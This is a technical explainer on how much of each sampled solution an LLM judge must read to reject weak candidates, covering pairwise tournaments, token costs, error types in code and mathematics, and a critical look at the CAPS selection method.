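# How much of a model's output a judge must see to reject weak candidate solutions

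## Choosing among many sampled solutions, and the cost of reading them

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and draws each partly at random, so it will often write two different solutions if given the same problem twice, and one may be right and the other wrong. Developers therefore sample a pool of N complete attempts, called candidates, and pick one to submit. When there is no answer key or test suite, a language model often acts as the judge, and it may be the same model that wrote the candidates. If the solutions are long and the judge makes many comparisons, it can have to read several times as much text as the model wrote in total. This has led to interest in showing the judge only part of each candidate, at least when it only has to reject the weak ones.

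### What a pool holds that one sample misses

Pass@1 is the share of problems on which the selected candidate is correct. Without selection, it is the model's success rate on a single try. Pass@N is the share of problems on which at least one of the N candidates is correct, so it is the highest Pass@1 that any method of selecting from those candidates can reach.

The gap between them comes entirely from problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^k, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines Pass@k as the average of 1−(1−p)^k over all problems. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, sixteen attempts have about an 81% chance of including at least one correct solution. More attempts don't help with problems that the model always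 or never solves.

The gap between how often a single attempt is correct and how often a pool of attempts contains a correct solution can be large. In *CAPS*, a paper on a method that rejects half the pool based on partial views, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2026) sampled sixteen candidates per problem from Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. On LiveCodeBench-v5, a set of 279 programming problems, a single attempt was correct 26.2% of the time, while the pool contained a correct program for 47.0% of the problems. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, the corresponding figures for another small model were 20.8% and 66.7%. Stronger systems also leave a gap. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks.

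Sampling many solutions helps less when the judge can't reliably identify the correct ones. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports a 42.0% success rate for single attempts on one set of terminal tasks, against 85.0% when a perfect judge picks from 32 attempts. The best judge in that comparison, GLM-5.2, recovered 53% of the difference, and the small models recovered 28–31%. Even modest unreliability can lose much of the gain. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered grade-school mathematics problems correctly 20.9% of the time, and a perfect judge choosing from 32 samples raised that to 77.2%. Flipping a random 10% of the judge's verdicts lowered the figure to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%.

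Majority voting avoids the judge by submitting the most common answer, and it reached 45.5% in the same experiment. But voting needs answers that software can match against each other, such as numbers. It is harder to apply to computer programs, because two correct ones will seldom be identical. Voting also fails whenever the correct answer is in the minority, which happens frequently on hard problems.

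### Scores or pairs

The obvious way to use a judge is pointwise. The judge scores each candidate separately from 1 to 10, and the highest-scoring one is selected. This needs only N calls for N candidates, but the scores cluster at the top of the scale. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem on which the judge gave full marks to 12 of 16 candidates, though only 4 were correct. The program it selected passed the worked examples but was too slow on large inputs. On another problem, the only correct candidate scored 8 and a wrong one scored 10.

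Scores from separate calls also lack a common scale. The judge scores each candidate without seeing the others, so an 8 from one call and a 9 from the next may not be comparable. A pairwise judgment doesn't need a common scale, because the judge sees two candidates in one call and picks the better one.

How much direct comparison helps depends on the test. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses in two ways, by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while direct comparison tied on 3.9%. Recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captured, rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison. On 3,662 pairs, the scores had tied although the reference labels favored one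 response. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it nearly always chose a response, and it chose correctly 78.5% of the time. So it could tell many of these responses apart, even though its separate scores didn't show this. The overall gain is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs set a normal response against a deliberately bad one. Landesberg also notes that the advantage did not always hold in stricter tests with four candidates.

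Part of the problem is rounding, which can be fixed without giving up scores. Kwok and colleagues found that an ordinary judge, which reports only its most probable score, tied on 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. When they instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, the judge's accuracy in ranking a successful attempt above a failed one rose from 73.1% to 77.5%.

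For code and mathematics, the evidence fairly consistently favors comparing solutions in pairs over scoring them one at a time. Singh and colleagues raised the success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the CodeContests programming benchmark from 66.1% with pointwise scoring to 73.3% with pairwise comparison. Lin and colleagues ran both methods on four models and five benchmarks. Across all combinations, unaided sampling averaged 37.7%, pointwise scoring 40.6%, and the pairwise method of Singh and colleagues 46.5%.

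### From pairwise judgments to one choice

A list of pairwise verdicts is not yet a choice, and the usual way of turning it into one comes from sport.

In a knockout, the loser of each match is eliminated and the winner advances. Each match removes exactly one candidate, so sixteen candidates need fifteen matches, the fewest of any format. But a single bad verdict, or an early match between the two best candidates, can eliminate a strong one. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses this format and reports that such losses were rarely a concern in practice, though it decides each match by majority vote among several judgments, which should make bad verdicts rarer.

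A round-robin compares every candidate with every other. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, used it to rank ten responses at a time, giving one point per win. Any single verdict has little effect on the ranking, but N candidates require N(N−1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten candidates and 120 for sixteen.

A Swiss tournament is a compromise between a knockout and a round-robin. Every candidate stays in, and each round pairs candidates with similar records. Chess organizers use it when there are too many players for a round-robin. It also suits a judge with many candidates, because comparing the current leader with the current last place provides little information.

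*OpenDeepThink* (2026) compares each candidate with four random peers and fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a strength score and uses the difference between two scores to calculate the probability that one candidate beats the other. This penalizes a candidate less for happening to face strong opponents than a raw win count would. Kwok and colleagues first compare each candidate with its neighbors in a ring, then compare all of them with a few early leaders. They report better results than V1-Infer with fewer comparisons.

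V1-Infer is the method of Singh and colleagues, and it makes a useful baseline because the judge reads both candidates in full every time. It is a Swiss tournament that steers comparisons toward the candidates it has not yet separated. In each call the judge rates both candidates from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and the win counts in proportion to its margin:

w = max(|r₁ − r₂| / 9, τ)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two ratings, and τ is a small floor that ensures near-ties still count. A candidate's standing is its weighted share of wins. Suppose it wins one match 9 to 3 and loses another 5 to 6. The win has a weight of 0.67 and the loss 0.11, so its standing is 0.67/0.78, or about 0.86, compared with an unweighted win rate of 0.5.

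The method compares candidates in two phases. It first pairs them at random, then gives extra comparisons to any that have had too few, against opponents of similar standing. This prevents a good candidate from being overlooked after one unlucky judgment. Once every candidate has had the minimum number of comparisons, the method sorts the pool by standing and uses the remaining comparisons on neighbors in the ranking, preferring close pairs that it has not yet compared. The strongest published setting has a budget of three comparisons per candidate, or 48 for a pool of sixteen.

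The careful pairing improves results. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench-v6, a later set of 131 problems, V1-Infer reached 76.3%, compared with 72.5% for the same number of comparisons between random pairs. Lin and colleagues reran V1-Infer with the same model, benchmark and budget and got only 64.1%. Absolute scores evidently depend a good deal on the set-up, so comparing methods within one paper is safer than comparing them across the two.

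### The bill

Lin and colleagues put the average candidate at about 4,000 tokens. A comparison contains two of them plus roughly 500 tokens of instructions, which makes 8,500. At that price the choice of format matters a lot:

| Format | Comparisons for 16 candidates | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 15 | 127,500 |
| Ring and leaders (Kwok and colleagues), two leaders | 45 | 382,500 |
| V1-Infer | 48 | 408,000 |
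| Round-robin | 120 | 1,020,000 |

V1-Infer reads an estimated 408,000 tokens per problem. The sixteen candidates together contain only about 64,000, but the judge reads each one in full six times on average, including candidates that have already lost badly. The estimate is a little high for some benchmarks. On the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench-v6, V1-Infer with Qwen3-14B used 44.0 million tokens, or about 336,000 per problem. With 32 candidates, it used about 882,000 per problem.

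These figures count only the tokens the judge reads. Hardware processes input tokens faster than it generates new ones, so reading the candidates is less expensive relative to writing them than the token counts suggest. The spending is still strange, because the judge reads two full solutions for every comparison, even an easy one. Most research on these tournaments has focused on choosing which pairs to compare.

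### Rejecting is a different job from accepting

A judge in a tournament eliminates candidates and finally accepts one as the answer. Wrongly eliminating a candidate has very different consequences from wrongly accepting one.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a judge by two separate rates, which makes the difference easy to see. Let τ now stand for the probability that the judge passes a correct candidate, f for the probability that it passes a wrong one, and p for the share of candidates that are correct. Among the candidates that pass, the correct share is

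τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, so that τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If half the candidates are correct, 90% of those it accepts are correct. If only one in twenty is correct, the figure drops to 32%, because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones 19 to 1. This probably explains much of the damage from flipping a tenth of the verdicts in the grade-school mathematics experiment. A judge needs a very low f to accept answers reliably on hard problems, where few candidates are correct.

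A judge used only to eliminate candidates can pass many wrong ones, as long as it rarely rejects correct ones. If 2 of 16 candidates are correct, and the judge passes 95% of correct candidates and half of the wrong ones, about nine survive on average, seven of them wrong. A survivor picked at random shouldn't be submitted, but the pool has shrunk by almost half and probably still contains both correct solutions. The wrong candidates that survive only add some reading later.

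Elimination probably needs less text than acceptance, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a solution and that flaw may be visible early. For example, if a program's opening lines commit it to checking every pair among a million items, it will run out of time however well the rest is written. Accepting a program requires confidence that it has no fatal flaw anywhere, including in its boundary conditions, which is hard to get without reading all of it. Lin and colleagues also argue that the final choice depends only on the order of the strongest few candidates, so the others don't need to be ranked precisely, and that many pairs of candidates already differ in their final answer or opening strategy.

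The argument is plausible but has some obvious holes. Many fatal flaws are deep inside a solution, and a correct but unusual candidate may look worse in its first twenty lines than a conventional wrong one. Pairwise elimination also removes one candidate and promotes the other even when both are correct or both are wrong. Losing a correct solution is tolerable when the pool contains several, but when it contains exactly one, as in the example from Singh and colleagues, a single mistaken rejection leaves no correct solution to choose.

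Limits on how much a judge can read matter well beyond contest problems. Scalable oversight means supervising models whose work is too long or too hard for the supervisor to check unaided. One proposed method is debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already needs such methods. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude writes 90% of the company's code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there in August. Human reviewers could not read all of this work in full, and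 a model that reads it for them uses extra compute, as V1-Infer does.

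## What a partial view can and cannot reveal

Whether a judge can reject a candidate solution after seeing only part of it depends on where the flaws are. Some wrong solutions have an obvious flaw in their first few lines, while others differ from a correct solution by a single character near the end.

### An extract from a finished solution

A partial view applies a fixed rule φ to every finished candidate c. The judge receives the whole problem statement and the extract φ(c) instead of c. The full view is the special case φ(c) = c. Lin and colleagues define their views this way. CAPS uses the opening lines for code, and the final answer with some surrounding text for mathematics.

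Other ways to limit what a judge reads go wrong for different reasons. A developer could withhold the task itself, or the sources a candidate relied on. For example, even a judge that reads every line of a program can't tell whether it is too slow without knowing how large the input can be.

A developer could also keep the full text and have a smaller, cheaper model read it. Lin and colleagues argue against this because the two candidates make up most of the tokens in a comparison, whichever model reads them. They are right that a smaller model doesn't reduce the number of tokens, but it uses less compute on each one, so it can still save money. A small model may overlook a bug in the full text that a better model might catch, whereas no model can catch a bug in a line that φ removed.

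Finally, a judge can assess a solution while the model is still writing it, but then the judge has to predict how the solution will turn out. A finished solution is already right or wrong, and the judge can be shown an extract from any part of it, including the end.

### When two extracts match

Suppose two candidates a and b have the same extract, so φ(a) = φ(b). A judge that sees only the extract gets the same input for both, so any given verdict is as likely for a as for b. If it compares a with b, it sees the same text twice and can only guess. If it compares each with a third candidate, a and b have the same chance of winning. This is true however capable the judge is.

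Extracts seldom match exactly, since two programs will usually name their variables differently. But the limit still applies if the differences are unrelated to correctness. Suppose 60% of the candidates that open in a certain way are correct, and nothing else in their openings helps to tell which. A judge can do no better than to call them all correct and be right 60% of the time. In general, if a share p of the candidates with a given extract are correct, no judge can classify more than max(p, 1−p) of them correctly.

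This is an upper limit, and real judges may do worse. A longer extract raises the limit, but it helps only if the judge can find the fault in the extra text.

### Refuting and certifying

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state formally, for step-by-step reasoning, why one fault is enough to reject a solution. Let e_t be 1 if the first t steps contain an error, and 0 if they don't. An error in the first t steps is also in the first t+1, so e_t can change from 0 to 1 but never back. For a solution with T steps,

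e_T = max(e₁, e₂, …, e_T)

and the solution is wrong exactly when this equals 1. If a judge reads the first five of twenty steps and finds an error, then e₅ = 1, so e₂₀ = 1 as well, and it can reject the solution without reading on. If the five steps are clean, e₂₀ could still be either 0 or 1.

A clean opening can raise a judge's confidence in a solution, but an error lowers it much more. Suppose each of the twenty steps has a 98% chance of being sound, independently of the others. The solution then has a 67% chance of being correct. Seeing five sound steps raises that chance to 74%, while seeing one error lowers it to zero.

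A sound rejection therefore needs three things to be true:

1. A fault of this kind makes the whole solution fail.
2. The fault is inside the extract.
3. The judge recognizes it, and doesn't mistake an unfamiliar but valid approach for a fault.

Certifying a solution also depends on the text outside the extract, and the extract gives only indirect evidence of that text, such as whether the visible part looks careful.

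### Faults that a later step repairs

Models often correct themselves, which weakens the first premise. Jia and colleagues leave this possibility out of their main argument and address it in an appendix. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) distinguishes error propagation, in which later steps build on a mistake, from error cessation, in which a later step corrects the mistake or restarts with a sound approach. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a model label a step as incorrect even if later reasoning fixes it and reaches the right answer. That makes sense for training a model to grade individual steps, but when selecting solutions, it would be a mistake to reject one whose final answer is right.

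Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often a wrong step leads to a wrong final answer. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had solved correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step, for instance by changing a number or confidently asserting a wrong answer, then deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Across 21,238 continuations, the final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On all three, a judge that rejected every solution with a visibly wrong step would have rejected mostly solutions with correct final answers.

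On the grade-school problems, the model carried on with the correct reasoning without mentioning the error 94.5% of the time, and explicitly corrected the step only 1.6% of the time. On the harder tasks, the share of wrong answers ranged from 16.2% on a task about sarcasm to 96.8% on one about geometric shapes.

These rates probably understate the damage from natural errors. Jia and Mu planted errors in solutions the model had otherwise got right, whereas a model's own mistake may come from a weakness that will cause the same mistake again. But a model trained specially for reasoning let fewer of the planted errors through, so the problem may be worse for extracts from modern reasoning models.

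The first premise is more reliable for programs and final answers than for written reasoning. If a program runs a slow loop, no later line can recover the time, and nothing comes after a final answer to repair it. The premise can still fail for programs, because the opening lines may define a slow function that the program only calls on small inputs.

### Wrong method or wrong execution

The second premise, that the extract contains the fault, depends on the kind of fault. An algorithm-level error is a choice of method that would fail even if carried out perfectly. An implementation-level error is a mistake in carrying out a sound method, such as a wrong boundary or an arithmetic slip. Lin and colleagues want a partial view to keep what a judge needs to detect algorithm-level errors and leave out what matters only to the implementation. They assume that the opening of a program does roughly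 this.

A small programming task shows how this can work. The input is a list of 200,000 numbers and a limit K, and the program must count the pairs whose sum is at most K. Candidate A checks every pair:

```
n, K = map(int, input().split())
a = list(map(int, input().split()))
count = 0
for i in range(n):
    for j in range(i + 1, n):
        if a[i] + a[j] <= K:
            count += 1
print(count)
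```

Checking every pair would eventually give the right count, but there are about 20 billion pairs. Even at a hundred million checks per second, this would take more than three minutes, and contest problems usually allow a few seconds.

Candidate C sorts the list first and then works inward from both ends:

```
n, K = map(int, input().split())
a = list(map(int, input().split()))
a.sort()
i, j, count = 0, n - 1, 0
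while i < j:
    if a[i] + a[j] <= K:
        count += j - i
        i += 1
    else:
        j -= 1
print(count)
```

If the smallest remaining number plus the largest is at most K, the smallest forms a valid pair with every other remaining number. The program counts those pairs at once and moves to the next smallest. If the sum exceeds K, the largest number can't be in any remaining valid pair, so the program drops it. Sorting takes a few million comparisons, and the loop runs fewer than 200,000 times.

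Candidate B differs from C only in its sixth line, which has < instead of <=, so B misses every pair whose sum is exactly K. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and K = 5, C correctly counts four pairs, while B counts two. B passes any test in which no pair adds up to exactly K.

Now suppose the judge sees only the first five lines of each candidate. Both of A's nested loops are visible, so a judge that knows the size of the input can reject A. B and C have identical first five lines, so no judge can tell them apart. Comparing A with C correctly eliminates A. Comparing A with B also eliminates A but keeps B, another wrong candidate, which does no harm yet. When comparing B with C, however, the judge can only guess, and if these are the only three candidates, it eliminates the only correct solution half the time.

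These programs are so short that seeing one more line would let the judge decide. In a longer program, the strict inequality could be on line 60, and an extract long enough to include it would spare the judge little reading.

### Final answers in mathematics

Mathematics is somewhat different because the extract can include the result. Suppose a bag holds five red balls and three blue ones, and the problem asks for the probability of drawing two red balls without putting the first one back. The answer is 5/8 × 4/7 = 5/14. A candidate that adds the two fractions gets 67/56. No probability can exceed 1, so a judge who sees only the answer can reject it.

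Another candidate miscounts at the start and works with nine balls, five of them red. Its later arithmetic is correct, and it arrives at 5/9 × 4/8 = 5/18, or about 0.28, which is a plausible probability. An extract with only the answer and the last multiplication contains no internal error. The judge could catch the miscount by solving the original problem, which is easy here. On a hard problem, the judge may be no better at that than the model that wrote the candidates.

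Showing the judge only an extract also affects mathematics and code differently. Benchmarks usually grade mathematics by the final answer, so two candidates with the same answer are both right or both wrong. An extract that includes the answer therefore never hides the difference between a correct candidate and an incorrect one. The judge still has to work out which answer is right, and the missing reasoning might have helped with that. With code, the extract can hide the difference between a correct candidate and an incorrect one, as it does for B and C.

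### How common each kind of error is

If most wrong programs resembled A, a judge could reject most of them from their opening lines. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, offer the most useful evidence on this, because they separate choosing a method from writing the program. They collected 83 problems, each with a full test suite and an expert's written explanation of the solution, from seven university-level programming contests. Nineteen models then attempted every problem in three ways: directly, after writing their own plan, and with the expert's plan. The table gives the share of problems solved on a single try.

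| | No plan | Own plan | Expert plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| Average on the hardest third of problems | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |

Writing a plan first made no difference on average, but a correct plan helped a lot, so many failures come from the choice of method. Even with the expert's plan, the average model failed on 62.3% of the problems, because it misread the plan or implemented it badly.

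The expert's plan lowered the average model's failure rate from 76.8% to 62.3%, removing about a fifth of its failures. The share of failures that are algorithm-level may be larger, because one program can have both algorithm and implementation errors. A weak model that chooses the wrong method may also be unable to implement the right one, so it still fails when given a correct plan. For GPT-5, which implements plans more reliably, the expert's plan removed about half of the failures.

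Hadhoud and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's own plan with the expert's. For most models, the most common fault was a wrong algorithm. A human expert independently checked 22 of the plans, by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and agreed with Gemini on whether the plan was correct in 18 cases. The expert judged 15 plans correct and seven incorrect. Five of the seven used a wrong algorithm, and the other two had the right idea but were too slow. None of the seven led to a working program, while 12 of the 15 correct plans did. So in this small sample, seven of the ten failures came from the plan and three from the implementation.

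This is encouraging for partial views, but a wrong method may not look wrong in its opening lines. One problem concerned students from two faculties sitting in a row. According to the official explanation, it has a valid greedy solution, meaning one that makes the best immediate choice at each step, but many teams rushed to code an invalid one. Both models proposed greedy plans that were wrong. A judge who learned only that the method was greedy would have had little reason to reject them.

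The same study suggests that this is a general problem. Matching the expert's family of techniques, such as greedy or dynamic programming, was only weakly related to success. Across the 19 models, the correlation between a match and a working program ranged from −0.10 to 0.42, while the correlation between Gemini's verdict on the whole plan and a working program ranged from 0.39 to 0.79. Gemini could refer to the expert's plan, which a judge choosing among candidates normally can't, but the comparison still indicates how much the details of a method matter. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 began its plan with the same kind of two-dimensional method as the expert, then switched to a one-dimensional version and got it wrong.

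An older study also found that a model's failures came more often from a bad choice of method, and less often from bad implementation, than those of comparable humans. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had contest medalists diagnose 125 failed submissions by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025, and 125 by human contestants of similar strength. The model's submissions had 34 more errors in algorithm logic and 25 fewer in implementation logic. Because these figures are differences from human contestants, they don't give the share of the model's failures that were algorithm-level, and the model is now nearly two years old.

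Zheng and colleagues also found that o3-mini had 45 more submissions than the humans did that failed on the examples printed in the problem. Running the program on those examples would catch such failures without a judge. In a system that does this first, the judge sees only the candidates that pass, and their faults may be subtler than those in either study.

### Cases that the two categories don't settle

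A judge can't distinguish the two kinds of error from test results alone. A program with an invalid greedy method and a program with a wrong inequality both produce wrong answers. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) report that wrong answers made up 92% of GPT-4o's failures and 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, with only one timeout between the two models. But they ran each program on at most three public tests, and such tests are often small, so the lack of timeouts doesn't show that models rarely choose slow methods. Candidate A, for example, would pass easily if the lists had ten numbers.

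Timeouts are ambiguous as well. One of the 22 plans that the expert checked for Hadhoud and colleagues had a correct method, but the program ran out of time because it converted numbers to text at every check. By the definition above, this is an implementation-level error, because a more careful version of the same method would have passed. The models also generally did worse in Python than in C++, partly because Python programs can exceed the time limit even when the algorithm is sound. An opening reveals the language, but the judge would still have to estimate whether the program is three times too slow or just fast enough, which is much harder than noticing 20 billion checks.

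Some algorithm-level errors are deep inside a program. One contest problem required trying every rotation and position of a shape on a grid. DeepSeek-R1's plan did this correctly, but for each position it scanned every cell in the grid, when checking the boundary would have been enough. The outer structure matched a good solution, but the plan failed because of a slow inner step, which the opening of an output could easily leave out.

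An implementation-level error can also appear in the opening lines. The answer to the pair-counting task can be nearly 20 billion, while a signed 32-bit integer in C++ holds at most about 2.1 billion. A C++ version of candidate C that declares its counter as a 32-bit integer in those lines would fail on large inputs. The distinction between the two kinds of error is a useful guide to what an opening reveals, but whether a judge can see a fault depends on where it is in the code.

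The opening may also contain no program. Lin and colleagues note that some models write long reasoning before their solution. The first twenty lines may then come from the start of that reasoning, before the model has settled on a method.

### Stronger models and subtler errors

A crude mistake like candidate A's should become rarer as models improve. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 2,114 problem statements. They paired problems that have a fast algorithm with similar ones that are NP-complete, for which no known algorithm is fast on every large input. On the problems with a fast algorithm, two older open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, ran out of time on 60–70% of the test cases they failed. Stronger models such as Gemini-3.8-Flash rarely ran out of time, and their failures were a mixture of wrong answers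 and crashes.

Across all models, nearly half of the crashes were syntax or indentation errors, which a Python interpreter reports without a judge. The wrong answers are harder to classify. Some came from mishandled edge cases, which a judge who sees only the opening would probably miss, and others came from shortcuts where the problem needed an exact method.

Such a shortcut can make a wrong candidate look better than a correct one. On an NP-complete problem with small inputs, the right solution may be a well-designed exhaustive search that opens rather like candidate A. A wrong candidate may open with an elegant, fast algorithm that doesn't solve the problem. A judge that has learned to distrust slow loops could easily reject the correct candidate, which would violate the third premise.

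Other studies suggest that strong models still have trouble with efficiency. *VeriContest* (2026) reports that timeouts made up a growing share of errors for several of the strongest models on specification-to-code tasks. *InteractBench* (2026) tested programs that must discover hidden information through a limited number of queries, and found that inefficient querying limits frontier models too. Hadhoud and colleagues found timeouts unusually common among some of the stronger models, especially Claude models, whose approach was often plausible but lacked the required optimization.

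These findings are compatible. Timeouts may make up a larger share of a strong model's errors just because it makes fewer errors of other kinds. Strong models probably also write different kinds of slow programs. They seldom write a double loop where it is obviously too slow, but they may still miss the final optimization that makes a good method fast enough. That is an algorithm-level error, and the program's opening lines may still look correct.

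A judge that rejects only when it sees a fault can reject at most the share d of wrong candidates whose fault is visible in the extract, however capable it is. If d is one fifth, at least 80% of the wrong candidates pass, and a method that must discard half of the pool will discard many candidates without a visible reason. These studies sort errors by type, not by the line where they first become visible, so they don't give a value for d. That share probably falls as models stop making crude mistakes, and the judge then needs longer extracts to reject as many of the wrong candidates.

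## CAPS, a selection method that rejects half the pool on partial views

Cascaded Adaptive Pairwise Selection (CAPS), which Lin and colleagues published in May 2026, uses partial views to reject half of the candidates before the judge reads any in full. It is a cascade, meaning that checks that use few tokens come first and only the candidates that pass them go on to checks that use more. The model that wrote the candidates also judges them, and it needs no extra training. CAPS saves tokens because the judge makes fewer comparisons than in V1-Infer and, in the first round, reads only a short extract of each candidate.

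### Three views of a candidate

The shortest view is a signature, which software computes without calling the judge. For mathematics, the signature is the final answer in a standardized format. For code, it is a hash, a short string computed from the program's text that almost certainly changes if the text does. The partial view is an extract that averages about 250 tokens. The full view includes the candidate's reasoning and averages about 4,000 tokens.

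With sixteen candidates and no duplicates, the steps are:

| Step | Candidates before and after | What the judge reads | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging duplicates | 16 → 16 | Nothing | 0 |
| Partial-view round | 16 → 8 | Extracts | 8 |
| Full-view round | 8 → 4 | Whole candidates | 4 |
| Final | 4 → 1 | Whole candidates | 6 |

### Merging duplicates

CAPS groups the candidates that have the same signature and keeps the longest one from each group, because a shorter one may have been cut off. The size of the group affects the pairing and breaks ties, but it doesn't add to the candidate's score, so a wrong answer can't win just because many candidates gave it.

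In mathematics, merging can shrink the pool to a single candidate. On 43–53% of the contest problems, depending on the model and the contest, all sixteen candidates gave the same final answer. But the signature compares text, so it would treat 5/14 and 10/28 as different answers.

Merging has almost no effect on code. CAPS removes import statements, comments, blank lines and leading whitespace before computing the hash, but two programs still seldom match. Removing leading whitespace also creates a small risk of merging programs that behave differently, because Python uses it to mark which lines belong to a loop or a condition. Singh and colleagues show two patches to a plotting library that add the same condition but indent the next line differently, and only one fixed the bug.

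### Pairing strong with weak

CAPS then seeds the candidates, ranking them provisionally by the size of their groups. It pairs seed 1 with seed 16, seed 2 with seed 15, and so on to seeds 8 and 9. Lin and colleagues argue that a large difference in quality is easier to see in an extract than a small one, so these uneven pairs should give the most reliable verdicts. The pairing also stops the top seeds from eliminating each other in the first round.

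The CAPS paper says that this rule maximizes the gap within each pair, which isn't quite right. The gaps run from 15 places (1st and 16th) down to 1 (8th and 9th) and average 8, compared with about 5.7 for random pairs. Pairing 1st with 9th, 2nd with 10th and so on would put every pair 8 places apart, which gives the same average without pairing near-equals.

A bigger problem is that the seeds have to reflect quality. *Tournament design* (2024), a review of the research, notes that knockouts need seeding, while round-robins and Swiss tournaments such as V1-Infer don't. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated tournaments of 32 players under six sets of winning probabilities, with a million runs for each. Lin and colleagues cite this study for their pairing rule, but it found that seeding helped only marginally unless the organizers knew the true ranking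 with unrealistic accuracy.

In mathematics, the seeds measure how popular each answer is. Popular answers are often correct, but when the majority is wrong, the rule can pair a correct answer that only one candidate reached with the most popular wrong answer. The judge must then compare the two using only extracts.

For code, nearly every group contains one program, so nearly all the seeds are tied, and CAPS breaks the ties at random. The pairs in the partial-view round are therefore already close to random, and the argument about large gaps no longer applies. Yet accuracy on code fell by 2.1–2.9 points when Lin and colleagues replaced this pairing with random pairing, which is puzzling. The drop may have happened because the change also affected the full-view round, where the seeds do differ.

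### Scores that carry over

In each comparison, the judge picks a winner or declares a tie, and says whether its confidence is high or low. CAPS converts this into two ratings on the scale that V1-Infer uses. A high-confidence win becomes 9 to 3, a low-confidence win becomes 7 to 5, and a tie becomes 5 to 5. The weight w of the comparison then follows from V1-Infer's formula, with a floor of 0.05:

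| Verdict | Weight w |
|---|---|
| Win with high confidence | 0.67 |
| Win with low confidence | 0.22 |
| Tie | 0.05 |

Every candidate has a score S, which starts at zero. After candidate i meets candidate j, CAPS updates both:

S(i) ← S(i) + w·v

S(j) ← S(j) + w·(1 − v)

Here v is 1 if i won, 0 if it lost and ½ if they tied. The winner gains w and the loser gains nothing. CAPS keeps the candidate with the higher score and eliminates the other, even if the judge called a tie.

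In the partial-view round, both candidates start from zero, so the winner always survives. In the full-view round, candidates start with the scores they earned from the extracts. CAPS now seeds them by score and again pairs the highest with the lowest. Suppose four of the eight survivors won their first comparison with high confidence and four with low confidence. Each pair then has one candidate at 0.67 and one at 0.22. If the judge reads both in full and prefers the lower-scoring one with low confidence, its score rises only to 0.44 and CAPS eliminates it. It survives only if the judge prefers it with high confidence, which raises its score to 0.89.

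So a verdict on two extracts can override a verdict on two full solutions. The case for partial views was that they only have to reject bad candidates, but here they also give some survivors a head start. A candidate can get that head start by being paired with a terrible opponent, which is weak evidence that it is correct. CAPS could avoid this without using more tokens by choosing the pairs with the old scores and using only the full-view verdict to decide which candidates survive.

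Before the final, an optional rescue step can bring back one eliminated candidate. The judge then compares each of the four finalists with the other three, reading everything in full. CAPS ranks the finalists by their weighted share of wins, as in V1-Infer, but counts only these comparisons and uses earlier scores only to break ties. Because of the weights, the finalist with the most wins doesn't always come first. One that wins twice with low confidence and loses once with high confidence gets 0.44/1.11, or 0.40, while one that loses twice with low confidence and wins once with high confidence gets 0.60.

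The comparisons within a round are independent, so the judge can make them in parallel. *Mid-Harness* (2026) does this with four possible next actions for an agent working on the command line, comparing all six pairs at once. CAPS needs three parallel batches. V1-Infer compares each candidate at most once per batch, so its 48 comparisons need at least six batches.

### Two descriptions of the partial view

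Lin and colleagues describe the partial view differently in their main text and their appendix:

| | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | About the first 20 lines | The boxed final answer and about 300 tokens around it |
| Appendix | First and last 50 words of the reasoning, and the first 500 characters of the code | First and last 50 words of the reasoning, and the final answer |

The evidence about which version they used is mixed. Their instructions to the judge mention reasoning summaries, which fits the appendix. But they tested a different extract for models whose first 20 lines may be reasoning rather than code. That problem can arise only with the version in the main text, because the appendix version takes its code from the start of the final program. The average length of 250 tokens doesn't show which version they used, since either version's code extract could plausibly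 be about that long.

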